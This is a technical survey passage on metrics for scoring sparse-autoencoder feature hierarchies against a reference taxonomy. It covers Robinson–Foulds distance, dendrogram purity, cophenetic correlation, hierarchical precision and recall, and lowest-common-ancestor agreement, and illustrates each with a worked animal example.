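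Dix-Matthews, Hodkiewicz and Polpo (2026), in *ndscape*, tested whether structurally similar trees also behave similarly. Their trees were classifiers that choose among six or seven classes through a series of two-way decisions. They compared RF with two representations that list structural details, such as which classes each decision separates. One of these gives more weight to decisions near the root. RF was the weakest of the three on all ten measures. With seven classes, for example, they checked whether the ten trees nearest to the one that generated the data were among the 10% with the lowest bias. Average precision was 0.297 for the depth-weighted representation, 0.237 for the unweighted one and 0.179 for RF.

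That result doesn't transfer directly to SAEs. Decisions near the root affect every prediction in such a classifier, so weighting them more heavily should help, but the same weights may not suit a taxonomy. The researchers also projected each set of distances onto a two-dimensional map before scoring it. Smith found that such maps distort RF more than other distances, so the projection may account for part of RF's poor performance.

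Pairing similar splits does not always prevent saturation. Signor, Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing phylogenetic trees of stars with spectral graph distances*, built a tree of 201 Sun-like stars from their chemical composition, then rebuilt it after adding random noise to the measurements. RF, matching split distance and both information-based distances all rose steeply and levelled off once the noise reached about twice the typical measurement error. Stars this similar may not support a stable tree, in which case the steep rise was correct. An SAE hierarchy with edges near the coverage threshold could be similarly unstable, so it is worth rebuilding it from several samples of activations before comparing scores.

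Signor and colleagues recommend spectral distances, which compare numerical summaries of each tree's shape and branch lengths. These distances rose smoothly with the noise and don't require the trees to share any leaves. But they don't depend on which leaf is where, so they can't replace RF for scoring against a taxonomy. A copy of R with robin and whale swapped would have a spectral distance of zero from R, as long as the branch lengths stayed the same.

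## Dendrogram purity and cophenetic correlation

Dendrogram purity measures how well a tree keeps leaves of the same class together. It requires only one class label per leaf, such as "bird" or "mammal", whereas RF distance and its relatives require a whole reference tree. The metric comes from clustering research, where a dendrogram is a tree whose leaves are data points and whose inner nodes are groups of data points.

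Heller and Ghahramani (2005), in *Bayesian Hierarchical Clustering*, define it by a random draw:

1. Pick a leaf at random.
2. Pick another leaf of the same class at random.
3. Find the smallest subtree that contains both.
4. Work out what share of the leaves in that subtree belong to the class.

Dendrogram purity is the expected value of this share. It reaches 1 only if every class has a subtree to itself. Later papers usually write it as an average over pairs:

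$$DP(T)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P}\frac{|L(i,j)\cap C(i)|}{|L(i,j)|}$$

Here $P$ is the set of leaf pairs that share a class, $C(i)$ is the class of leaf $i$, and $L(i,j)$ is the set of leaves below the lowest common ancestor of $i$ and $j$.

In the worked example, the classes bird and mammal have three leaves each, which gives six pairs. In dictionary A, the smallest subtree containing any pair is the whole tree. Half of its leaves are birds and half are mammals, so every pair scores 0.5, and so does A. In B the pairs differ:

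| Pair | Leaves of the smallest subtree in B | Share in the class |
|---|---|---|
| robin, owl | robin, owl | 1 |
| robin, duck | all six | 1/2 |
| owl, duck | all six | 1/2 |
| dog, cat | dog, cat | 1 |
| dog, whale | duck, dog, cat, whale | 3/4 |
| cat, whale | duck, dog, cat, whale | 3/4 |

The shares add up to 4.5, so B's purity is 0.75. C scores 1, whether we use pet or carnivore as the lowest common ancestor of dog and cat.

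A's score of 0.5 is not evidence of structure, because any flat hierarchy over these leaves would score the same. This baseline depends on the class sizes. Naumov, Yaroslavtsev and Avdiukhin found in *Objective-Based Hierarchical Clustering of Deep Embedding Vectors* (2021) that a random tree scored 0.00 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, but 0.44 on a forest-type dataset with seven classes. The best method they tested on the forest data scored only 0.48. If we rescale the worked example so that a flat hierarchy scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1, A gets 0, B gets 0.5 and C gets 1.

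Published formulas also differ in whether they pair each leaf with itself, which affects scores on small trees. Naumov and colleagues divide by the sum of the squared class sizes, which includes these self-pairs. A self-pair always scores 1, so including them raises A to 0.67 and B to 0.83. With a thousand leaves per class, the difference is negligible.

### What purity does not measure

Dendrogram purity treats the reference taxonomy as a flat set of classes. Naumov and colleagues point out that a tree with a pure subtree for each class gets a perfect score, regardless of how those subtrees are arranged or structured internally.

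A tree can have a dendrogram purity of 1 and still misplace whole classes or the leaves within them. Suppose the classes are bird, carnivore and whale, and a dictionary puts whale next to the birds, under a node that excludes dog and cat. Its purity is 1 because the birds and the carnivores each still have their own subtree. If the classes are bird and mammal, a copy of R that groups dog with whale instead of cat still has a purity of 1. Purity also stays at 1 if carnivore is deleted from R or the birds are divided into extra groups. As with RF, swapping the labels "bird" and "mammal" on the inner nodes doesn't change the score.

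Heller and Ghahramani note that purity alone doesn't fully capture how the top of their tree differed from that of a tree built by average linkage, a standard method. On 800 newsgroup posts, the first split in their tree separated sport from cars and space, and the next splits separated baseball from hockey and cars from space. Average linkage began by splitting off one post, then two, then one more. Their method did have higher purity on newsgroup data (0.465 against 0.282).

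The choice of where to cut the taxonomy determines the classes and can change the result. A cut one level below bird and mammal puts dog and cat in the class carnivore and every other species in a class of its own, so dog and cat are the only pair in the same class.

| Classes | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| bird, mammal | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| carnivore, and four single species | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |

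B gets a perfect score at the lowest cut because its one mistake, the misplaced duck, no longer affects any pair. An evaluator could avoid picking a cut by averaging purity over the inner nodes of R below the root (bird, mammal and carnivore). The class for each node would be the leaves below it. A would then score 0.44, B 0.83 and C 1. This version would also penalize the copy of R that groups dog with whale, since the smallest subtree containing dog and cat would include whale.

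Different kinds of mistake can produce the same low purity score. If R loses its bird node and the three birds hang directly from animal, the hierarchy lacks a category and its purity is 0.75. B has the same purity because it puts ducks among the mammals.

### Large classes and small ones

A class with 100 leaves has 4,950 pairs, while a class with 10 leaves has 45. *An Online Hierarchical Algorithm for Extreme Clustering* (Kobren, Monath and colleagues, 2017) averages over pairs, so the larger class gets 99% of the two classes' combined weight. Heller and Ghahramani's original procedure picks a leaf first and then its partner, so the larger class gets 91%. The two versions agree when all classes are the same size. Class sizes in species taxonomies are very uneven, so a study should state which version it used.

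Averaging over classes instead of pairs would give all classes equal weight. *CAKR* (2025), a paper on comparing genomes, does this with a different kind of purity. For each label, the method finds the largest subtrees that contain only that label, squares each subtree's share of the label's leaves, and adds the squares. In B, the birds split into a pair and a single leaf, so they score 4/9 + 1/9 = 0.56. The mammals also score 0.56, because the duck leaves carnivore and whale as separate pure subtrees. A scores 0.33.

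This measure penalizes errors heavily in wide, shallow trees. If a mammal feature has 999 mammal species and one duck directly below it, the mammals form 999 separate pieces and score about 0.001. Their dendrogram purity would be 0.999. Since many feature hierarchies are wide and shallow, dendrogram purity seems the safer choice.

### Features or inputs as leaves

In ordinary clustering, the leaves are data points and the inner nodes are groups of them. Every node in an SAE's hierarchy is a feature, so the evaluator has to decide what to count as a leaf.

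When purity is applied to features, as in the worked example, it measures whether features for the same kind of thing sit together. This requires a matching, because unmatched features have no class. If they stay in the tree, they enlarge the subtrees and lower the purity, so the evaluator has to prune them. As under RF, the risk is that removing a badly matched feature improves the score.

The alternative is to use inputs, such as photographs with human labels. Each photograph goes under the feature that fires on it, and purity measures whether photographs of the same class end up in the same part of the hierarchy. The features don't need names, which is an advantage when the matching is unreliable.

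Dendrogram purity requires each input to have one place in the tree, but an input usually activates many features. One rule is to put each input under its most strongly active bottom-level feature. This loses less information when sibling features are rarely active together, as in Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE, but features in different branches can still be active at once. Many learned hierarchies are also collections of separate trees, so two inputs may have no common ancestor. Adding an artificial root above the trees gives every pair one. A same-class pair that meets only at this root scores the fraction of all inputs that belong to its class.

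The two choices of leaves give different scores for the same dictionary. Suppose there are 100 photographs of each species and every species feature is perfect. If the classes are bird and mammal, about a third of same-class pairs show the same species and sit under the same feature, where purity is 1. These pairs raise A's score from 0.5 to 0.67 and B's from 0.75 to 0.83. If the classes are the six species, A, B and C all score 1, because every same-class pair sits under a single feature and the hierarchy above it doesn't affect the score.

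### Least Hierarchical Distance

*From Logits to Hierarchies* (Palumbo, Vandenhirtz et al., 2024) makes a similar criticism of dendrogram purity in image clustering. Each leaf in its trees is a cluster of images. If 95% of the images in each class fall in the same cluster, then at least 90% of same-class pairs share a leaf, and the tree structure above the leaves affects at most the remaining 10%. Dendrogram purity then mostly measures how pure the leaves are.

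Their results mostly fit this pattern. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, their two best models had leaf purities of 0.896 and 0.698 and dendrogram purities of 0.803 and 0.502. But another method, HypHC, had a leaf purity of 0.560 and a dendrogram purity of only 0.011. Probably most images were in a few mixed clusters, while many tiny clusters were pure. A model can therefore score much higher on leaf purity than on dendrogram purity, at least when clusters differ greatly in size.

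As a complement, Palumbo and colleagues propose Least Hierarchical Distance, which uses only same-class pairs that fall in different leaves:

$$LHD(T)=\frac{1}{|\bar P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\bar P}\frac{\log_2 td(i,j)-1}{\log_2 K-1}$$

Here $\bar P$ is the set of those pairs, $td(i,j)$ is the number of edges on the path between their leaves, and $K$ is the number of clusters. Lower scores are better. Two sibling leaves are two edges apart and contribute 0. The longest possible path between leaves in a binary tree with $K$ leaves has $K$ edges and contributes 1.

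This measure rewards flat hierarchies. Dictionary A has no intermediate levels, so with the six species as leaves and $K=6$, every pair is two edges apart and A scores a perfect 0. The reference taxonomy R scores worse, at 0.12, because dog and cat are each three edges from whale. C also scores 0.12, and B scores 0.33.

Palumbo and colleagues noticed a version of this problem. On CIFAR-100, DeepECT built trees with only two or three leaves, yet its Least Hierarchical Distance was 0.121, better than the 0.235 of their own best model. They mark such scores as artefacts of overly shallow hierarchies. Their own algorithm can't produce a flat tree because it always merges two groups at a time, but SAEs can, and their trees are often nearly flat. Least Hierarchical Distance is therefore a poor choice for comparing SAEs.

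### Why researchers still use purity

Researchers still use dendrogram purity despite these criticisms. *Hyperbolic Continuous Structural Entropy for Hierarchical Clustering* (2025) calls it a holistic measure. In *Rethinking Divisive Hierarchical Clustering from a Distributional Perspective*, Zhang, Ting and colleagues (2026) quote Naumov and colleagues' objection and conclude that purity doesn't reflect the quality of a dendrogram. They still report it, alongside pictures of the trees.

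Purity always lies between 0 and 1, and one pass from the leaves to the root computes it exactly by counting how many same-class pairs first meet at each node. For very large trees, Kobren and colleagues estimate it from randomly drawn pairs. With 10,000 independent draws, the standard error is at most 0.005, however large the tree. The unordered edit distance has no comparable shortcut.

Purity also doesn't require cutting the learned tree into a single set of groups, a step that can change which method scores higher. In *Supervised Hierarchical Clustering with Exponential Linkage*, Yadav, Kobren and colleagues (2019) report results on publication records grouped by author. Trees from two of their training methods had purities of 90.7% and 85.3%, but F1 scores of 59.7% and 68.3% after being cut into flat groups. The researchers warn that scores for flat groups depend largely on how the cut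 is chosen.

Naumov and colleagues prefer measures that need no labels and give a tree a higher score when similar data points join low in the tree. These measures show whether a tree fits the data, but they can't replace purity for scoring against a taxonomy because they don't use the taxonomy. For an SAE, purity is a reasonable first check on whether broad classes stay together, if the study also reports the flat baseline and uses more than one cut.

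### Cophenetic correlation

Cophenetic correlation does take account of the levels above and inside the classes. The cophenetic distance between two leaves is the height of their lowest common ancestor, so leaves that join higher in the tree are farther apart. *Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* (Schnoering, Bresson and Vazirgiannis, 2026) uses this distance to split groups of Bitcoin addresses that join too high in the tree and so may belong to different people.

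The correlation originally served to check a dendrogram against the distances from which an algorithm had built it. To compare a learned hierarchy with a taxonomy, we can correlate the heights in one tree with the heights in the other:

$$r=\frac{\sum_{i<j}(s_{ij}-\bar s)(t_{ij}-\bar t)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}(s_{ij}-\bar s)^2\;\sum_{i<j}(t_{ij}-\bar t)^2}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ and $t_{ij}$ are the heights at which leaves $i$ and $j$ join in the two trees, and $\bar s$ and $\bar t$ are the averages over all pairs.

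Clustering algorithms assign a height to every merge, but feature hierarchies have no natural heights, so we have to choose some. Let animal have height 3, bird and mammal height 2, and carnivore height 1. For R and B, the 15 pairs of species are then:

| Pairs | Number | Height in R | Height in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog and cat | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| robin and owl | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| whale with dog or cat | 2 | 2 | 2 |
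| duck with robin or owl | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| duck with a mammal | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| robin or owl with a mammal | 6 | 3 | 3 |

B's correlation is 0.57, or 0.51 if the height of a node is instead the number of leaves below it, so the choice of heights has some effect. A's correlation is undefined because every pair joins at the same height, which makes the formula divide zero by zero. A study would need a rule for such cases, and counting them as 0 seems sensible.

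The cophenetic correlation for C is 1 if we take carnivore as the common ancestor of dog and cat, but 0.92 if we take pet, which is one step higher. Deleting carnivore from R also lowers the correlation to 0.92, but dendrogram purity stays at 1 when the classes are bird and mammal.

Doubling every height in one tree doesn't change the correlation, so a dictionary that consistently uses two steps where the taxonomy uses one isn't penalized. Levels missing from only some branches do lower the correlation. As with triplets, the broadest categories have the most influence. Nine of R's 15 pairs join at the root, as would nearly all pairs in a large taxonomy with many top-level branches.

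The pairs are not independent either, since moving only the duck changed five of the 15. The usual significance test for a correlation would therefore overstate the significance. A fairer test is to shuffle the species names on one tree many times and count how often the correlation is at least as high as the original.

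## Hierarchical precision and recall

Hierarchical precision and recall measure false and missing relations separately, while purity and RF distance combine these errors. Precision is the share of a dictionary's relations that the reference taxonomy also contains, and recall is the share of the taxonomy's relations that the dictionary contains. Both use the labels on inner nodes, which purity and RF distance ignore.

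The measures come from text classification. In 2005, Kiritchenko, Matwin and Famili, in *Functional Annotation of Genes Using Hierarchical Text Categorization*, sorted articles about yeast genes into the Gene Ontology, a DAG of gene functions. Ordinary precision and recall treat every wrong category as equally wrong, however close it is to the right one. They therefore extended both the true and the predicted category with all their ancestors. They left out the root, since every article belongs to it. If $\hat C_i$ is the extended set of true categories for article $i$ and $\hat C'_i$ the extended set of predicted ones, then

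$$hP=\frac{\sum_i|\hat C_i\cap\hat C'_i|}{\sum_i|\hat C'_i|},\qquad hR=\frac{\sum_i|\hat C_i\cap\hat C'_i|}{\sum_i|\hat C_i|},\qquad hF_\beta=\frac{(\beta^2+1)\,hP\,hR}{\beta^2\,hP+hR}$$

With $\beta=1$, precision and recall have equal weight. The software library HiClass uses the same formulas.

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into the reference tree R and labels an owl "robin". The extended sets are {owl, bird} and {robin, bird}, so precision and recall are both 1/2. If it labels the owl "whale", both are 0. If it stops at "bird", precision is 1 and recall is 1/2. A dog labelled "cat" scores 2/3 on both, because carnivore and mammal are correct. Kiritchenko and colleagues wanted confusing two siblings deep in a hierarchy to be penalized less than confusing two near the top, because they considered it less harmful.

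These formulas would measure how well an SAE's features classify inputs if applied to it unchanged. They would not test the learned edges, because the ancestors in both the predicted and true label sets come from the reference taxonomy.

### From categories to hierarchies

To compare two hierarchies, we sum over concepts instead of articles, comparing each concept's ancestors in one hierarchy with its ancestors in the other. This is the same as listing every ancestor–descendant pair in each hierarchy and counting the pairs that appear in both. A simpler version counts only parent–child pairs.

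R has 9 edges and 18 ancestor–descendant pairs. Bird and mammal have one ancestor each, dog and cat have three, and the other five concepts below the root have two.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges: precision | 0/6 = 0 | 8/9 = 0.89 | 9/14 = 0.64 |
| Edges: recall | 0/9 = 0 | 8/9 = 0.89 | 9/9 = 1 |
| Edges: F1 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Ancestor pairs: precision | 6/6 = 1 | 17/18 = 0.94 | 18/31 = 0.58 |
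| Ancestor pairs: recall | 6/18 = 0.33 | 17/18 = 0.94 | 18/18 = 1 |
| Ancestor pairs: F1 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.73 |

B has one false pair, mammal–duck, and lacks one true pair, bird–duck. C's three extra features add 13 pairs. "Leashed dog" and "sleeping dog" add five each, one for each ancestor, and "pet" adds three because it is paired with animal, dog and cat.

These counts include the root but not the concept itself, whereas Kiritchenko and colleagues include the concept and exclude the root. The scores are the same here because switching to their convention replaces one entry with another for each concept below the root, and R contains either both entries or neither.

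Either convention gives A credit for pairs that are easy to get right. Half of R's 18 pairs have "animal" as the ancestor, and any hierarchy with "animal" at the top gets those pairs right for every concept it contains. If we leave out both the root and the concept itself, A has no pairs, so its recall is 0 and its precision is undefined. B then scores 8/9 on both measures, and C has a precision of 9/19 and a recall of 1.

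### Edges or ancestor pairs

The two versions differ mainly in how they treat skipped levels. Dictionary A's edge from animal to robin skips a level, so the edge version counts it as an error, while the pair version counts it as correct. In the pair version, missing levels lower only recall. Since real feature hierarchies are shallow, ancestor pairs are the better basis for precision.

Recall can still be very low. The H-SAE that Grandien and colleagues tested has 5,776 edges and two levels, so it also has 5,776 ancestor pairs. WordNet's noun hierarchy has 75,850 edges and 663,508 ancestor pairs, according to *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings* (2025). Even if all of the H-SAE's edges were in WordNet, its recall would be 7.6% on edges and at most 0.9% on pairs.

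A hierarchy can achieve high precision by including very few edges. A dictionary whose only edge ran from animal to dog would have a pair precision of 1 but a recall of 1/18. Raising the coverage threshold $\tau$ has a similar effect on an inferred graph, because fewer edges remain and those are more likely to be correct. A precision score is therefore hard to interpret without the recall at the same threshold.

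*Chain-of-Layer* (2024), a paper on building taxonomies with language models, calls edge F1 stricter than ancestor F1. In its results for Graph2Taxo, an earlier system, edge F1 was 1.7 to 3.4 points below ancestor F1 on three taxonomies. A and B follow this pattern, but C does not, because an extra feature low in the hierarchy adds only one edge but many ancestor pairs.

A misplaced branch can also reverse the order. Suppose carnivore had 100 species below it and a dictionary put the whole branch under bird. One of 107 edges would be wrong, so edge precision would be 0.99. But carnivore and all 100 species would have bird as a false ancestor, so pair precision would be 211/312, or 0.68. *SPARROW* (2026) therefore reports ancestor F1 alongside edge F1, with a separate F1 for the concepts themselves.

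Edge scores also depend on how researchers prune the graph. If a dictionary keeps a shortcut from animal to dog as well as the path through mammal and carnivore, the shortcut counts as a false edge but adds no new ancestor-descendant pair. Edge scores from two studies are comparable only if both applied a transitive reduction, as Grandien and colleagues do.

The TExEval contests, in which programs arrange a given list of terms into a taxonomy, show how little edge scores can reveal about the whole. Bordea, Faralli and Navigli (2015) ran the first, with 45 taxonomies from six teams. The second, described by Bordea, Lefever and Buitelaar (2016), in *SemEval-2016 Task 13*, included a baseline that simply put a phrase under any term it begins or ends with, such as "network science" under "science". On English terms, this baseline had the highest average edge F1:

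| | Edge F1 | Similarity of groups | Disconnected pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| String baseline | 0.33 | 0.01 | 36.8 |
| TAXI | 0.32 | 0.29 | 1 |
| QASSIT | 0.22 | 0.40 | 1 |

The middle column compares how the two taxonomies group terms at each level. The baseline found many correct edges, but they formed dozens of disconnected fragments. Scoring ancestor pairs would have revealed some of this fragmentation, because a fragment has no path to the concepts that should be above it.

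A high pair score doesn't guarantee intact groups. B gets 17 of 18 pairs right, but only one of its three nontrivial clusters matches R. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a larger test in which AI agents sort records into folders, found the same pattern, with the F1 for complete groups well below the score for relations in every comparison. In one set of tasks, the reference had an average of 2.62 top-level groups, while Claude Haiku 4.5 made 11.32. GPT-6.1 Sol came close with 2.86, but it still split an average of 1.18 reference groups per task.

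### Overlap measures from ontology learning

Researchers who build ontologies, which are formal inventories of concepts and their relations, developed a similar family of measures. Alexander Maedche and Steffen Staab compare a concept's "semantic cotopy" in each hierarchy. The cotopy is the concept itself plus everything above and below it. In R, the cotopy of carnivore is {animal, mammal, carnivore, dog, cat}. The taxonomic overlap of a concept found in both hierarchies is the Jaccard overlap of its two cotopies:

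$$TO(c)=\frac{|SC_1(c)\cap SC_2(c)|}{|SC_1(c)\cup SC_2(c)|}$$

Averaging over the concepts that each dictionary shares with R gives 0.62 for A, 0.92 for B and 0.86 for C. C loses points because its extra features enlarge the cotopies of animal, mammal, carnivore, dog and cat.

Dellschaft and Staab (2006), in *On How to Perform a Gold Standard Based Evaluation of Ontology Learning*, separate the quality of the concepts from the quality of their arrangement. They keep only concepts found in both hierarchies and leave each concept out of its own cotopy. Otherwise, every leaf of a flat hierarchy gets credit for matching itself. With $CSC_D(c)$ and $CSC_R(c)$ for the resulting sets in the dictionary and the reference, and $S$ for the shared concepts,

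$$TP=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{c\in S}\frac{|CSC_D(c)\cap CSC_R(c)|}{|CSC_D(c)|}$$

Taxonomic recall has the same form as taxonomic precision, but with $|CSC_R(c)|$ in the denominator. A second harmonic mean combines the F1 of precision and recall with the share of reference concepts that the learned hierarchy contains.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average taxonomic overlap | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
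| Taxonomic F1 on shared concepts | 1 | 0.93 | 1 |
| Share of R's concepts present | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
| Combined score | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1 |

A gets a perfect taxonomic F1 because its seven concepts are arranged correctly relative to one another. Its three missing categories affect only the next row. Separating the two is useful if a study reports both rows, but taxonomic F1 alone would give a flat hierarchy the same score as C. Plain taxonomic overlap ranks B above C, but the combined score reverses that order because C's extra features no longer count.

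### Features with no reference concept

The same choice arises for ancestor pairs. If we count only pairs in which both features match a reference concept, the 13 pairs that involve "pet", "leashed dog" or "sleeping dog" drop out of C's total. C's precision then rises from 18/31 to 18/18 and its F1 from 0.73 to 1, so it overtakes B. Its edge precision also rises to 1.

For a large dictionary, edge precision can depend more on how the metric treats unmatched features than on what the dictionary has learned. Peng and colleagues extracted 114,762 parent–child pairs from their dictionary of 131,072 features, while their species taxonomy contains 453 pairs. If all 453 were among the extracted pairs and every other pair counted as an error, edge precision would be 0.4%. If pairs with unmatched features were excluded, it could be 100%. Counting them as errors would make edge precision mostly a measure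 of dictionary size, as with unit-cost edit distance.

Leaving out pairs that contain unmatched features seems right for a taxonomy that covers only part of what a network represents, but the evaluator should list all ancestor pairs before dropping those features. Suppose a dictionary has an unmatched "furry mammal" feature between mammal and carnivore. The mammal–carnivore pair is still counted, because mammal is an ancestor of carnivore. If the evaluator lists only direct edges, dropping "furry mammal" removes both edges that connect the two, and the dictionary appears to lack the link.

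Recall should still cover every concept in the taxonomy. Otherwise the three concepts A lacks would not count, and its recall would be 6/6. Counting missing concepts also limits how much a failed match can raise the score. If B's misplaced duck feature missed the F1 cutoff and dropped out, B's pair precision would rise to 1, but its recall would fall to 16/18, so its pair F1 would barely change, from 0.944 to 0.941. The limit is weaker for direct edges, where losing the feature would raise B's edge F1 from 0.89 to 0.94.

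Under this lenient policy, however, a dictionary could contain thousands of meaningless features without losing any precision. Counting the unmatched features separately would reveal this. *Controlled Knowledge Engineering for Taxonomy Induction with Tool-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) does something similar for taxonomies built by language models. It reports the rate of extraneous entities and the coverage of the given terms alongside precision and recall, and checks whether each output is a valid tree.

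### True relations that the taxonomy lacks

Some relations missing from a reference taxonomy are true, such as the one between dog and "leashed dog". A taxonomy can also omit a valid link between two concepts it contains. The organisers of the first TExEval contest, part of the SemEval series, planned to use WordNet's relations as a baseline and expected low recall, because WordNet only partly covers most technical fields. A dictionary with good features for such a field would instead have low precision when scored against WordNet.

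The most direct remedy is to check a sample by hand. In the second contest, one annotator judged up to 100 unlisted edges for each system and domain. The USAAR system produced 540 edges for food terms. Its edge F1 of 0.36 against WordNet implies that about 381 were listed, a precision of 0.71. The annotator accepted 81% of the sampled unlisted edges, which would raise the precision to about 0.94. For TAXI, the same calculation raises precision from 0.26 to about 0.50. Acceptance rates elsewhere were as low as 0 to 2%, so a correction measured on one system can't be applied to another.

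The result also depends on what annotators count as correct. Under Bordea and colleagues' rules, annotators reject an edge from food to lemon as too generic, because lemon belongs more precisely under fruit. All six of A's edges would fail by that standard, even though they are true.

Checking edges by hand is slow, so *Reference-Free Evaluation of Taxonomies* (2025) uses language models to estimate whether an edge is true, based on whether one statement follows from another. For example, being a robin implies being a bird. Prompting a small general-purpose model worked about as well as using models trained for this task. However, the false edges in one of the tests joined random concepts with no common ancestor except the root. Such edges, like "sofa is a kind of fruit", are easier to reject than "owl is a kind of carnivore", which is the kind of mistake more likely in a feature hierarchy.

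Any such check on an SAE has to test whether the child is a kind of the parent. *Features have life history. And we should care* classed nearly all of the 916 edges mentioned earlier, and 95.2% of another 3,409, as predictive, not taxonomic. An annotator who accepted any sensible association would make the hierarchy look far more like a taxonomy than it is.

### Concepts with many ancestors

Kosmopoulos, Partalas and colleagues (*Evaluation Measures for Hierarchical Classification*, 2013) object that ancestor sets penalize mistakes too heavily when a node has many ancestors. Suppose R had ten more levels between bird and duck, and a dictionary had them all but still put duck under mammal. There would be one wrong edge, as in B, but duck would lack eleven of its true ancestors instead of one. In a deep reference like WordNet, the score depends heavily on a few long branches. Dog has 14 ancestors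 there, while a concept just below the root has one.

Extra parents can lower hierarchical precision. In one of Kosmopoulos and colleagues' examples, the true and predicted categories are siblings and the precision is 2/3, counting the root. If the predicted category gets a second parent, the precision falls to 1/2, even though the two categories are still siblings. Each level added above both categories raises the score, although the mistake is the same. Kosmopoulos and colleagues propose extending each category's set of ancestors only as far as the lowest common ancestor.

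A simpler adjustment is to compute precision and recall for each concept and then average them, as Dellschaft and Staab do with cotopies. A badly misplaced deep concept then counts no more in the average than a shallow one. Averaging doesn't help with extra parents, and a misplaced branch still lowers the score of every concept inside it.

It is unclear how serious the problem is in practice. Kosmopoulos and colleagues found that the choice of measure changed the ranking of real systems in two large text-classification contests, but their argument about which ranking is better relies mainly on small constructed cases. Cerri (2015) compared several measures on variations of real datasets and recommended hierarchical precision and recall. Stein, Jaques and Valiati (2018), in *An Analysis of Hierarchical Text Classification Using Word Embeddings*, point out that Kiritchenko and colleagues offered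 no experimental evidence that their measures were better than the traditional ones. These studies all concern classifiers, where each mistake affects one document. The problem probably matters more in a feature hierarchy, because one wrong edge near the top affects every concept below it.

### Partial versions on real dictionaries

The closest published measurements on real SAEs cover precision or recall, but not both against the same taxonomy.

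Peng and colleagues' count of recovered parent–child pairs resembles recall. It covers 216 pairs of letters and two-letter prefixes, 87 pairs of continents and countries, and the 453 species pairs. The count does not use learned edges, so it is only an upper limit on edge recall.

Cao and colleagues measured something closer to precision. They sampled 100 parent features from the more frequently active half of each dictionary, proposed children for them, and counted the share of pairs that passed both their coverage and reconstruction tests. Tree SAE had substantially more passing pairs than the other SAEs. Within Tree SAE, built-in edges passed slightly more often than pairs chosen by the similarity of their directions. The measure doesn't use a human taxonomy or penalize a dictionary for missing relations.

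*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* takes pairs of human concepts, one nested inside the other, and tests whether each pair stays nested in an SAE, merges into a single node or loses its nesting. Between 12% and 63% of pairs lost their nesting, with higher rates for smaller child concepts and for SAEs with more active features. A parent that missed most of its child was the cause in only 1.5% to 22% of pairs, so this kind of absorption explains little of the loss. The paper recommends reporting all these outcomes next to a random control. A plain recall score would count a merged pair and a pair with no nesting as the same failure, although a merged pair might separate in a larger dictionary.

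Precision and recall can both be computed when the true graph is known. In *When Trees Are Not Enough*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) test their method on a small synthetic model. They count a feature as correct only if its complete set of parents is right, which is stricter than scoring single edges. Their method recovered every parent set. By the same criterion, B would get eight of R's nine non-root concepts right and C only seven, because "pet" gives dog and cat a parent that R lacks.

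## Lowest-common-ancestor agreement

The lowest common ancestor (LCA) of two concepts is the deepest node above both. Comparing LCAs is narrower than hierarchical precision and recall, which use all the ancestors of each concept. Researchers use LCAs to compare two trees, to grade a classifier's mistakes, and to find where a single feature belongs in a taxonomy. "LCA agreement" could refer to any of these, but only the comparison of two trees, as usually defined, tests the edges of a learned hierarchy.

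### Comparing pairs of leaves

Pairwise agreement is the share of leaf pairs whose LCA is the same concept in the dictionary $D$ and the reference $R$:

$$\text{agreement}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P}\mathbf{1}\left[LCA_D(i,j)=LCA_R(i,j)\right]$$

Here $P$ is the set of all leaf pairs. The six species in the worked example form 15 pairs:

| Pairs | Number | LCA in R | LCA in A | LCA in B | LCA in C |
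|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| robin and owl | 1 | bird | animal | bird | bird |
| duck with robin or owl | 2 | bird | animal | animal | bird |
| dog and cat | 1 | carnivore | animal | carnivore | carnivore or pet |
| whale with dog or cat | 2 | mammal | animal | mammal | mammal |
| duck with a mammal | 3 | animal | animal | mammal | animal |
| robin or owl with a mammal | 6 | animal | animal | animal | animal |

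A agrees with R on 9 of the 15 pairs, and B agrees on 10. C agrees on all 15 if we take carnivore as the LCA of dog and cat, which is reasonable because "pet" has no counterpart in R and the evaluator can skip unmatched features when looking for an LCA. If we chose pet instead, C would agree on 14.

A has no groups, but it gets only one fewer pair right than B. This is because nine pairs of species have the root of R as their lowest common ancestor, and a flat hierarchy gets all nine right. On a large taxonomy with ten top-level branches of equal size, a flat hierarchy would score about 0.90.

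Leaving out the pairs that meet at the root of R gives 0/6 for A, 4/6 for B and 6/6 for C. But this version doesn't penalize false groupings. A dictionary that put the whole mammal branch under bird would still score 6/6, although every bird would meet every mammal at "bird". We can detect these groupings by also computing precision, the share of correct LCAs among the pairs that meet below the dictionary's root. This dictionary's precision is 6/15. B's is 4/7, because its duck meets three mammals at "mammal".

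Pairwise agreement also uses the labels on inner nodes. The copy of R with "bird" and "mammal" swapped gets a perfect score on RF distance and dendrogram purity but agrees with R on only 10 of 15 pairs.

Large categories affect the score more. Deleting bird from R changes three pairs, deleting mammal changes two and deleting carnivore changes one. We can weight categories equally by computing agreement separately for the pairs that meet at each inner node of R below the root and averaging the results. B gets one of the three bird pairs right and all the mammal and carnivore pairs, so it scores 0.78. A scores 0 and C scores 1.

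*nni+* (2025), a paper on comparing the mutation histories of tumours, objects to counting pairs because one misplaced mutation can change many of them. A misplaced leaf does limited damage, since each leaf belongs to only $2/n$ of the pairs, or 0.2% with 1,000 leaves. A misplaced branch can do much more. Moving carnivore, along with dog and cat, from mammal to bird leaves only 7 of 15 pairs in agreement, fewer than the flat hierarchy A has.

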